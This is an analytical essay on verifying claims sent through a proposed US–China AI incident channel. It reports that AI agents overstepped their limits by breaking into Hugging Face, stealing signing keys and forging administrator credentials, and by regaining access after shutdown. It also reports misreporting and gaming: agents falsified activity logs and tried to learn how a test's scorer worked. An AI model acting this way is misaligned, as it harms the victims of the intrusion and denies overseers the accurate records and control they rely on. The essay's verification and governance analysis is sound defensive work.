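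A government could use questions sent through the channel to find out what the other side can detect. A KGB officer sounded out Washington in a similar way in August 1969 by asking about a possible attack on China's nuclear sites. In an AI case, a government that had secretly entered ten foreign networks could report one of the intrusions as an accident and ask whether the other side had seen anything similar. If the reply mentioned two more of the ten, the sender would learn that the other side knew about at least three, and it could abandon those and continue with the other seven.

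The defenders could protect themselves by discussing only the network named in the notice. But if the incident were a real accident, they would be withholding the information needed to stop it. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how it protected sensitive information. Karson and Koh would exclude intelligence exchange and attribution from the channel.

Finally, an official might sincerely pass on false information from a company or an AI system, as Dobrynin did with false information from Moscow. A company might deceive both governments by understating an incident to its own, because it fears new regulation or a fall in its share price. An AI system could also mislead them without anyone at the company lying. According to VOA, the agents at Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, the records that engineers use to reconstruct what a system did. An engineer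 who trusted such logs would give his managers a false account in good faith, and they could pass it to a regulator, who could pass it to Beijing.

AI can mislead the accuser as well. According to Al Bayan's summary, which dates the episode to 26 September, an AI-assisted intelligence report misidentified a Chinese ship in the Middle East and claimed that it was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship before senior officials learned that the claim was wrong. If Washington had confronted Beijing through a crisis channel in the meantime, an American official would have made a false accusation in good faith.

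Honest falsehoods of this kind are probably the most likely of the five, because no one has to decide to deceive. A disguised attack would be rarer but could do the most damage, because the victim might hold back while the attack continued.

### Whether trust invites misuse

These conjectures suggest a general argument against relying on the channel. It is useful only if the receiver believes the messages sent through it, but a receiver who believes a message is less likely to check it. Sooner or later, one side will have more to gain from a lie than from preserving the channel, and the trust built up by then will help the lie succeed. If this is right, deception becomes more tempting as the channel works better.

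A message can be useful even if the recipient doesn't believe it. Western governments did not believe Shoigu's allegation of a plot, but his officials named sites, so inspectors knew where to go. Similarly, if a notice that an AI agent has escaped includes the times and network addresses the agent used, defenders know where to look even if they distrust the sender. Belief matters much more for claims that recipients cannot test quickly, such as "nobody ordered this" or "no copies remain".

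Whether officials believe a message instead of checking it depends on the people and the organisation. In 1962 belief mostly did not replace checking, since American officials cut back the U-2 flights because they feared losing an aircraft, not because they believed Moscow. A hotline has some protection that Bolshakov's channel lacked, because it leaves a written record and more people can read each message. If technical staff handled the notices, as Triolo proposes, they could compare them with data from their own networks, but they might also grow complacent after several years of accurate notices about minor incidents.

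The strongest part of the argument is the claim that a government will eventually have enough to gain from a lie to risk the channel. Ordinarily, neither government would take that risk to hide a minor breach. But if a government thought that a few months' lead in AI would decide the competition permanently, the possible gain could outweigh the channel's entire future value, even with a high risk of discovery. Until then, a patient deceiver of the kind Axelrod and Iliev modelled would send honest notices.

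So the argument applies to rare, important claims that the receiver cannot check in time, but not to most routine notices. The danger is that the receiver will treat a good record on routine notices as evidence that the rare claims are true. The Kennedys made this mistake when they trusted Bolshakov's assurances about Cuba because of his good record.

### When "it was an accident" is believable

People generally give more weight to an admission that harms the speaker than to a denial that helps them. "Our agent broke into your network, but it was an accident" contains both. The first half accepts responsibility and reveals poor control over a dangerous system. The second half denies intent. A deliberate attacker would make the same excuse, and could do so just as easily, so pairing it with an admission does not show that it is true.

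A message calling an intrusion an accident is more believable if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything. Suppose that of 200 intrusions from one country into another, 140 are accidents and 60 are deliberate. If the government admits to half of the accidents, it sends 70 honest messages. If the victim has already complained, a deliberate attacker needs an excuse and might claim an accident 60% of the time, which adds 36 false messages. About 34% of the 106 messages would then be false. Since only 30% of the intrusions were deliberate, a message sent after a complaint should not reassure the victim at all.

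If nobody has complained, a deliberate attacker has little reason to draw attention to himself. He might volunteer the story 5% of the time, which would produce only 3 false messages alongside the 70 honest ones, so the victim could put the chance of a deliberate attack at about 4%.

Late reporting by companies therefore delays the response and also makes the government's account less credible. If a government first learns about an escaped agent when a foreign ministry complains, its admission is less likely to be believed and may look like an excuse, even if it is true.

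The receiver also has a reason to keep quiet for a while, as Kennedy did with Gromyko. If it does not reveal that it has noticed an intrusion, it can see whether the other side reports the intrusion unprompted. But the agent may do more damage during the wait, and the receiver would be withholding a warning that the channel exists to carry. An attacker who suspected that the receiver already knew could also rush to claim that the intrusion was an accident, so even an early message would not prove that it was one.

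### Whether a flawed channel is better than silence

Matthew Kroenig, an American strategist, argues in *Foreign Policy* that cooperation with China on controlling AI is a fantasy. According to the summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *World Roundup*, he wants Washington to push ahead in the AI race until Beijing can be trusted. His objection is reasonable against a treaty that would limit American AI based on Chinese promises, but it is less convincing against a channel for notices, which doesn't limit either side's AI and lets each side decide how much to believe.

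The political case for the channel starts with the risk of not having one. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November, imagined AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He wrote, in a passage quoted by The Straits Times, that it is unclear how either government could then assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. He called a hotline "a step in the right direction". Kelly and colleagues argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Karson and Koh argue against waiting for better company reporting, because the risks are growing quickly and a channel takes time to set up.

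Failing to communicate has done great harm before. In 1950 Washington received indirect warnings that China would enter the Korean War if American forces crossed the 38th parallel, but it did not ask Beijing whether to take them seriously. A War on the Rocks article calls the results calamitous, though it concedes that Beijing rarely uses its crisis links with Washington during a crisis. *Call me maybe hotlines and global catastrophic risk*, a study for the charity Founders Pledge, accepts that the effectiveness of hotlines is uncertain. It argues that a hotline that could limit or end a nuclear war would be worth having even if its chance of working were small, because such a war could kill so many people.

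That reasoning leaves out the harm a believed lie could do. Suppose there are 100 serious intrusions in a tense period, 60 accidents and 40 attacks. Retaliating against an accident does 10 units of harm, and failing to respond to an attack does 20. With no channel, the victim cannot tell accidents from attacks, so its better choice is to retaliate every time, which does 600 units of harm in total.

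If a channel is added and the other government promptly reports half of its accidents, the victim waits when it gets a notice and retaliates when it does not. It still wrongly retaliates against the 30 unreported accidents, which does 300 units of harm. If 5 of the 40 attacks also come with a false notice, waiting in those cases adds 100 units. The total is 400, so the channel is well worth having despite the false notices. If 20 attacks come with a false notice, the total rises to 700, which is worse than having no channel. The channel breaks even when 15 attacks come with a false notice.

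A victim that knew the notices were this unreliable could ignore them and return to a total of 600. The channel is therefore worse than having no channel only if the victim trusts it more than it should. But unless the victim had another way to check the notices, it would learn how many were false only by being deceived.

Karson and Koh want the two governments to use the channel routinely, not just in emergencies, to keep it in working order. Routine use could also help to test it. China will detect some American accidents without being told, and the United States will detect some Chinese ones. Each could compare the notices it receives with what it already knew and count the incidents the other side left out. Neither would know which of its own accidents the other had detected, so each would risk being caught whenever it hid one.

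## How claims about an AI incident could be verified

A record of routine notices can show whether a government usually reports its accidents, but not whether one alarming message is true. Suppose engineers in country B find an AI agent in the network that controls their power grid. They trace it to servers in country A, and B complains. Two hours later, A's government replies that an experimental agent escaped from a company's test, that nobody ordered it into the grid, and that the company has shut it down.

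OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Outside researchers later examined OpenAI's records, so the case gives some evidence of what B could learn about the agent in its grid, and how soon.

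B can check some of the claims in A's reply much more easily than others. B needs to know whether the message is really from A's government, whether the event happened as described, whether anyone intended it, whether it is over, and what A left out.

### Is the caller genuine?

A third country that wanted A and B to fight might forge a message, and so might a criminal who wanted B to lower its guard. Digital signatures make this difficult. A's office signs each message with a secret private key, and B's office checks the signature with the matching public key, which the governments exchanged in person beforehand. If anyone changes a word in transit, the check fails. B's ambassador can also ask an official he knows at A's foreign ministry to confirm the message, so a forger would have to control both routes.

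A signature proves that somebody used A's key, but not that A's government approved the message. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI described agents stealing a signing key from an internal software store and using it to forge administrator credentials, which the software accepted. Governments would need to keep the channel's keys on equipment not connected to ordinary networks.

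B cannot learn from either check whether the caller knows the facts. Dobrynin was a genuine ambassador in September 1962, but his promise about missiles was false.

### Did it happen as A describes?

B's own network records are its best evidence because A does not control them, just as Khrushchev did not control the U-2 photographs of October 1962. Good records would show which machines the agent entered and when, whose password it used, and what it did there.

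Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows how much a victim can learn this way. The company detected the intrusion with its own monitoring and announced it on 16 July, three days after it ended. It used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Commercial AI models refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran an openly available model on its own computers. B's grid operator would be wise to have such a model ready.

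Hugging Face still did not know which AI model was behind the attack, and its records did not reliably show what the agents were trying to do. In its later timeline, quoted by Schneier on Security, the company inferred that the agents were trying to steal the answers to a test. But investigators who saw OpenAI's internal records concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

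On 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended, OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely culprits. It had found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies had found these details separately, so coincidence was unlikely.

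B can create a similar test by holding some details back. If its records show that the agent entered through a contractor's account at 3:14 a.m., it can ask A for the account and the time before revealing them. A correct answer would show that A has real information about the intrusion, but not that the intrusion was an accident, since a deliberate attacker would have the same information.

### How a fingerprint protects the logs

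B's records cover only what happened inside B's network. The agent's instructions and earlier movements are in A's logs, which A could edit before showing them to anyone. A cryptographic commitment exposes later editing without making A reveal the logs immediately:

1. A's engineers copy the logs of a server the agent used into a file and add a long random number, which they keep secret.
2. They run the file through a public hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a fingerprint of 64 characters.
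3. A sends the fingerprint to B, and B records when it arrived.
4. Later, A gives the whole file, including the random number, to B or to investigators both sides accept.
5. They run the same function on the file and compare the result with the fingerprint B received.

If A has changed "substation 12" to "substation 21" in the meantime, the two fingerprints will differ. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. B cannot recover the file from the fingerprint, and the random number stops B from testing guesses about what the file says.

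The method cannot expose anything A did before it sent the fingerprint. If an official deleted an order at 8:00 and A sent the fingerprint at 9:00, the later comparison would show a match. The fingerprints would also match if the agent itself had written false entries. The outside investigators of the July incident reviewed activity records and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them. The cases they noticed were small tests, but the investigators could not rule out more careful falsification.

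A could also prepare an honest file and an edited one, send fingerprints of both, and later reveal whichever file suited it. B should therefore accept only one fingerprint for each server and period, and require a list of all the servers involved. If B's records show traffic from a server that is not on the list, A has left something out. B should send fingerprints of its own records too, so that A cannot accuse it of changing its evidence afterward.

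A would have less opportunity to edit its logs if it fingerprinted them routinely, before anything went wrong. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that would fingerprint all data as it enters or leaves a data centre. The operator would keep the original data, and an auditor could later require any part of it to be checked in a secure facility, without reading it himself.

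Random checks of this kind are good at finding widespread cheating but poor at finding a single decisive record. If an operator misreports one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record. If one order is hidden among a million records, the same number of checks has about a 0.3% chance of finding it. In the grid case, investigators would do better to use B's records to choose which hours and addresses to examine.

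The device is still only a design. It also depends on somebody watching the building, because an operator could otherwise run a cable around the device.

### What outside investigators learned about the July attack

Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt examined the incident from inside OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They took no payment from OpenAI.

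| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI staff link suspicious network activity to a test but let the test continue |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the intrusion to its own agents |
| 29 July | OpenAI and the outside investigators agree on seven questions |
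| 26 August | OpenAI and the investigators publish separate reports |

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the reasoning the models wrote as they worked, and about 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had set up without permission. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and used roughly $400,000 worth of AI analysis, which OpenAI provided free.

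With this access, they established that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model. OpenAI had given these agents tests that involved breaking into software, and had instructed them to use only one specified weakness in each test.

The investigators also tested whether OpenAI had given them enough data. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written them. From this they concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. Investigators in the grid case could similarly pick connections from B's records and look for each one in A's logs.

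OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but it invited the investigators back twice to examine more data, and they significantly revised their report as a result. If A and B had demanded a verdict after the first visit, it would have been less reliable.

The investigators could not run the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, although agents had first used a message board in May. The investigators also had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered some of the attackers. They found no sign that it had lied to them but were not confident they would have noticed.

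A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that OpenAI had demanded "extremely restrictive terms" and then taken credit for an independent investigation. He wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. The objection is fair, though the investigators openly described the restrictions, so readers could allow for them.

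The investigation took four weeks from the agreement to the published report, and its scope was narrow. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR expects a full investigation, which would include how training produced the behaviour, to take weeks or months. It would probably take longer if a foreign government had to admit the investigators, especially if the agent had come from a military laboratory.

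### Was it intended?

Even if an intrusion into B's grid used the methods of professional attackers, that would not prove that anyone in A had ordered it. The agents at Hugging Face collected passwords, set up a way to keep sending commands to the machines they had entered, and encrypted some of the data they took. Professional attackers do the same, but OpenAI described the agents' actions as unintended.

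The agent's instructions would be better evidence. An explicit order to enter the grid would prove that the intrusion was deliberate. But a harmless instruction would not clear A, because officers could have given the real order aloud, or set up an ordinary test in a poorly sealed environment, expecting the agent to escape.

Details of the model's training might show whether its developers should have foreseen an escape, but they are also among the details a company most wants to protect. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it removed some information about the research model's training and use from the published investigation.

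Arms inspectors have an easier task because they can measure a physical object. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors told two outwardly identical Soviet missiles apart by the neutrons from their warheads. They argue that AI has no equivalent test that would detect harmful behaviour in advance. Researchers are trying to interpret what happens inside AI models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive. Even conclusive evidence about the model would not show what an officer in A had wanted it to do.

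A's claim that nobody gave an order is also negative, so one document could disprove it, but no number of documents could prove it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) includes this unequal burden of proof among the main difficulties of checking agreements on AI.

People who know about an order may be the best way to discover it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, though they are unsure how well they would work. Much depends on how many people know about the order and how loyal they are. If each of them had a 2% chance of reporting it within a month, the chance that at least one would do so is 64% with 50 people (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) and about 10% with 5. An employee who went straight to B's government might also be charged with spying,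 so he would need a neutral office to report to and protection from his own government.

### Is it over, and what did A leave out?

B can see when the agent's traffic stops, but the agent may only be inactive, or a copy may be running elsewhere. OpenAI's experience shows how easily a company can be wrong about whether it has contained its agents. In early July it took the compromised software store offline, replaced it and erased the agents' messages. It restarted its tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a new way to exchange messages. After the attack, staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work with the research model's family. On 29 July they found and stopped one more version, so an announcement on the 23rd that every version was off would have been an honest mistake.

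Stopping the original agent may not be enough either. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found signing material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. B should therefore change its passwords and rebuild the affected machines, as Hugging Face did, even if it believes A's assurance.

Inspectors at A's data centre could confirm that the company had switched off particular servers, but they could not rule out a copy running on a rented computer elsewhere. The methods that Baker and colleagues describe are meant for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, and one agent in a power network might need only a few chips.

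A is also likely to leave out other victims. OpenAI's agents had also used accounts belonging to other companies' customers, and they launched the attack from one customer's program on a cloud service. A might report the intrusion into B's grid without mentioning a water company that the same agent had entered. B should ask specifically about other networks and warn their operators without waiting for a complete answer.

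Outside investigators can also make omissions easier to see. Wijk and colleagues state at the top of their report whether OpenAI removed anything important to their conclusions that the text does not describe. If the investigators of the grid incident could not make such a statement, B would know its doubts about A's account were justified.

### Tools that exist and tools still to be built

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually check large AI projects in six largely independent ways. States could use security features inside chips, devices that intercept data between chips, and sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use. They could also rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. The methods that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. A determined state could probably get around the technical methods until researchers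 and manufacturers make much more progress.

Harack and colleagues assessed agreements to detect and respond to AI emergencies, which are closer to the grid case. They judged that states could not verify such agreements in 2025, and answered only "maybe" for after five years of serious effort. They thought states could verify rules on computing in data centres after the same five years. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that governments would want to verify even secret military uses of AI.

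Some methods of inspecting buildings and chips are further along. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as possible now, but cites an earlier finding that the most demanding audits, which would include short-notice visits and destructive tests of hardware, are not yet feasible. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes remote video inspection as relatively established, and a way of checking a chip's location as new. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a chip that replies to a trusted server within a thousandth of a second can be at most 150 kilometres away from it, but the delay doesn't show what the chip is doing.

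Researchers are trying to work out what a chip is doing from its electricity use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured an Nvidia H200 chip as it trained models, ran them and did other work. Some recordings included training hidden within work declared as serving users.

| Tool | What B could check with it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed messages and a second route | Who sent the notice | Exists, but governments must exchange keys first |
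| B's network records | What the agent did in the grid | Exists, though quality varies |
| Fingerprints of logs | Whether A edited them later | Exists, but A and B need common rules |
| Outside investigators | Instructions, sequence of events, some omissions | Worked with one company's consent in July and August |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden orders and omissions | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
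| On-site inspection | Whether particular servers are off | Possible now, with A's consent |
| Fingerprints of all data-centre traffic | Undeclared activity in that centre | Design only |
| Readings of chip current | Whether a chip is doing its declared work | Laboratory measurements |

B would therefore have to rely mainly on ordinary computer security and on people. Most of the specialised equipment would not be ready for an incident this year, and much of it would be better suited to checking compliance with a treaty on large data centres.

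### Secrecy and false confidence

Opening the logs could harm both countries. A's logs might reveal an undisclosed software flaw, a company's trade secrets or the abilities of a military system. B's logs would show where its grid was weak and what its defenders could detect. If B suspected that A had attacked on purpose, it would be reluctant to hand over information that A could use to attack again.

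Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both countries have inspected and trust, where computers could check sensitive files and release only agreed results. Until someone builds one, a small team from countries acceptable to both sides could read the two sets of logs and answer a fixed list of questions. A and B would have to trust the team to keep their secrets. They might also dispute the team's answers, because they could not publish all the evidence.

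B could also become overconfident. It might confirm that the message was genuine, that A's description matched B's records and that the agent had stopped, and then accept that the intrusion was an accident, even though none of those checks tested whether it was intentional.

Suppose, as in the earlier example of notices sent after a complaint, that 34 of every 100 claims of an accident are false and conceal deliberate attacks. Suppose also that investigators would find no order in A's logs in 90% of real accidents and 60% of deliberate attacks. Out of 100 claims, they would find no order in about 59 accidents and 20 attacks, so finding none lowers the chance of an attack only from 34% to about 25%. If B wrongly assumes that guilty governments could hide an order just 10% of the time, it will put the chance at about 5%.

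More checks help less if they all depend on A. A's officials might choose which logs to share, pick which staff are interviewed and brief them beforehand. A report from a whistleblower or from B's own intelligence service would be stronger evidence because A had not arranged it.

### The first hour, day and month

The US-China channel is so far only an announced plan, with no published procedure for checking claims. A workable procedure would start with what B needs to know to protect its grid and leave slower questions for later.

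| Time | Country A | Country B | What B can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | Sends a signed notice with times and network addresses, cuts the agent's connections, copies its logs and sends their fingerprints | Confirms the notice by a second route, isolates the affected controls, and copies and fingerprints its own logs | Who sent the notice, but nothing about intent |
| First day | Stops related tests, lists the servers involved and any other networks the agent entered | Tests A's answers against details it held back, changes passwords and searches for other intrusions | Whether A's account fits B's records |
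| First month | Opens the fingerprinted logs to investigators and lets them interview staff | Gives the investigators its own records and watches for new activity | What the agent did and was told, with a revised but uncertain estimate of intent |

In the first hour, A should avoid saying more than it knows. "We have stopped every copy we have found" is safer than "We have shut it down", because A can correct it later without appearing to have lied. A should disconnect the servers from the network but leave them running until its engineers have copied the memory, because switching them off would destroy evidence.

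B has to protect the grid before it can know whether the intrusion was deliberate. It can run the affected substations by hand while it investigates, which would protect them from an attack and do little harm if the intrusion was an accident. Retaliation is much harder to undo, so B should wait for better evidence before retaliating, unless the damage is continuing.

The two governments should choose possible investigators before any incident. OpenAI took nine days after identifying its agents to agree on terms with METR and Redwood, and rival governments might take far longer. The investigators could give both sides a report marked provisional after about ten days and a fuller one at the end of the month.

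If A then refuses to open one of the files, B won't know what it says, but B will know which server and hours it covers, because A sent the fingerprint in the first hour.
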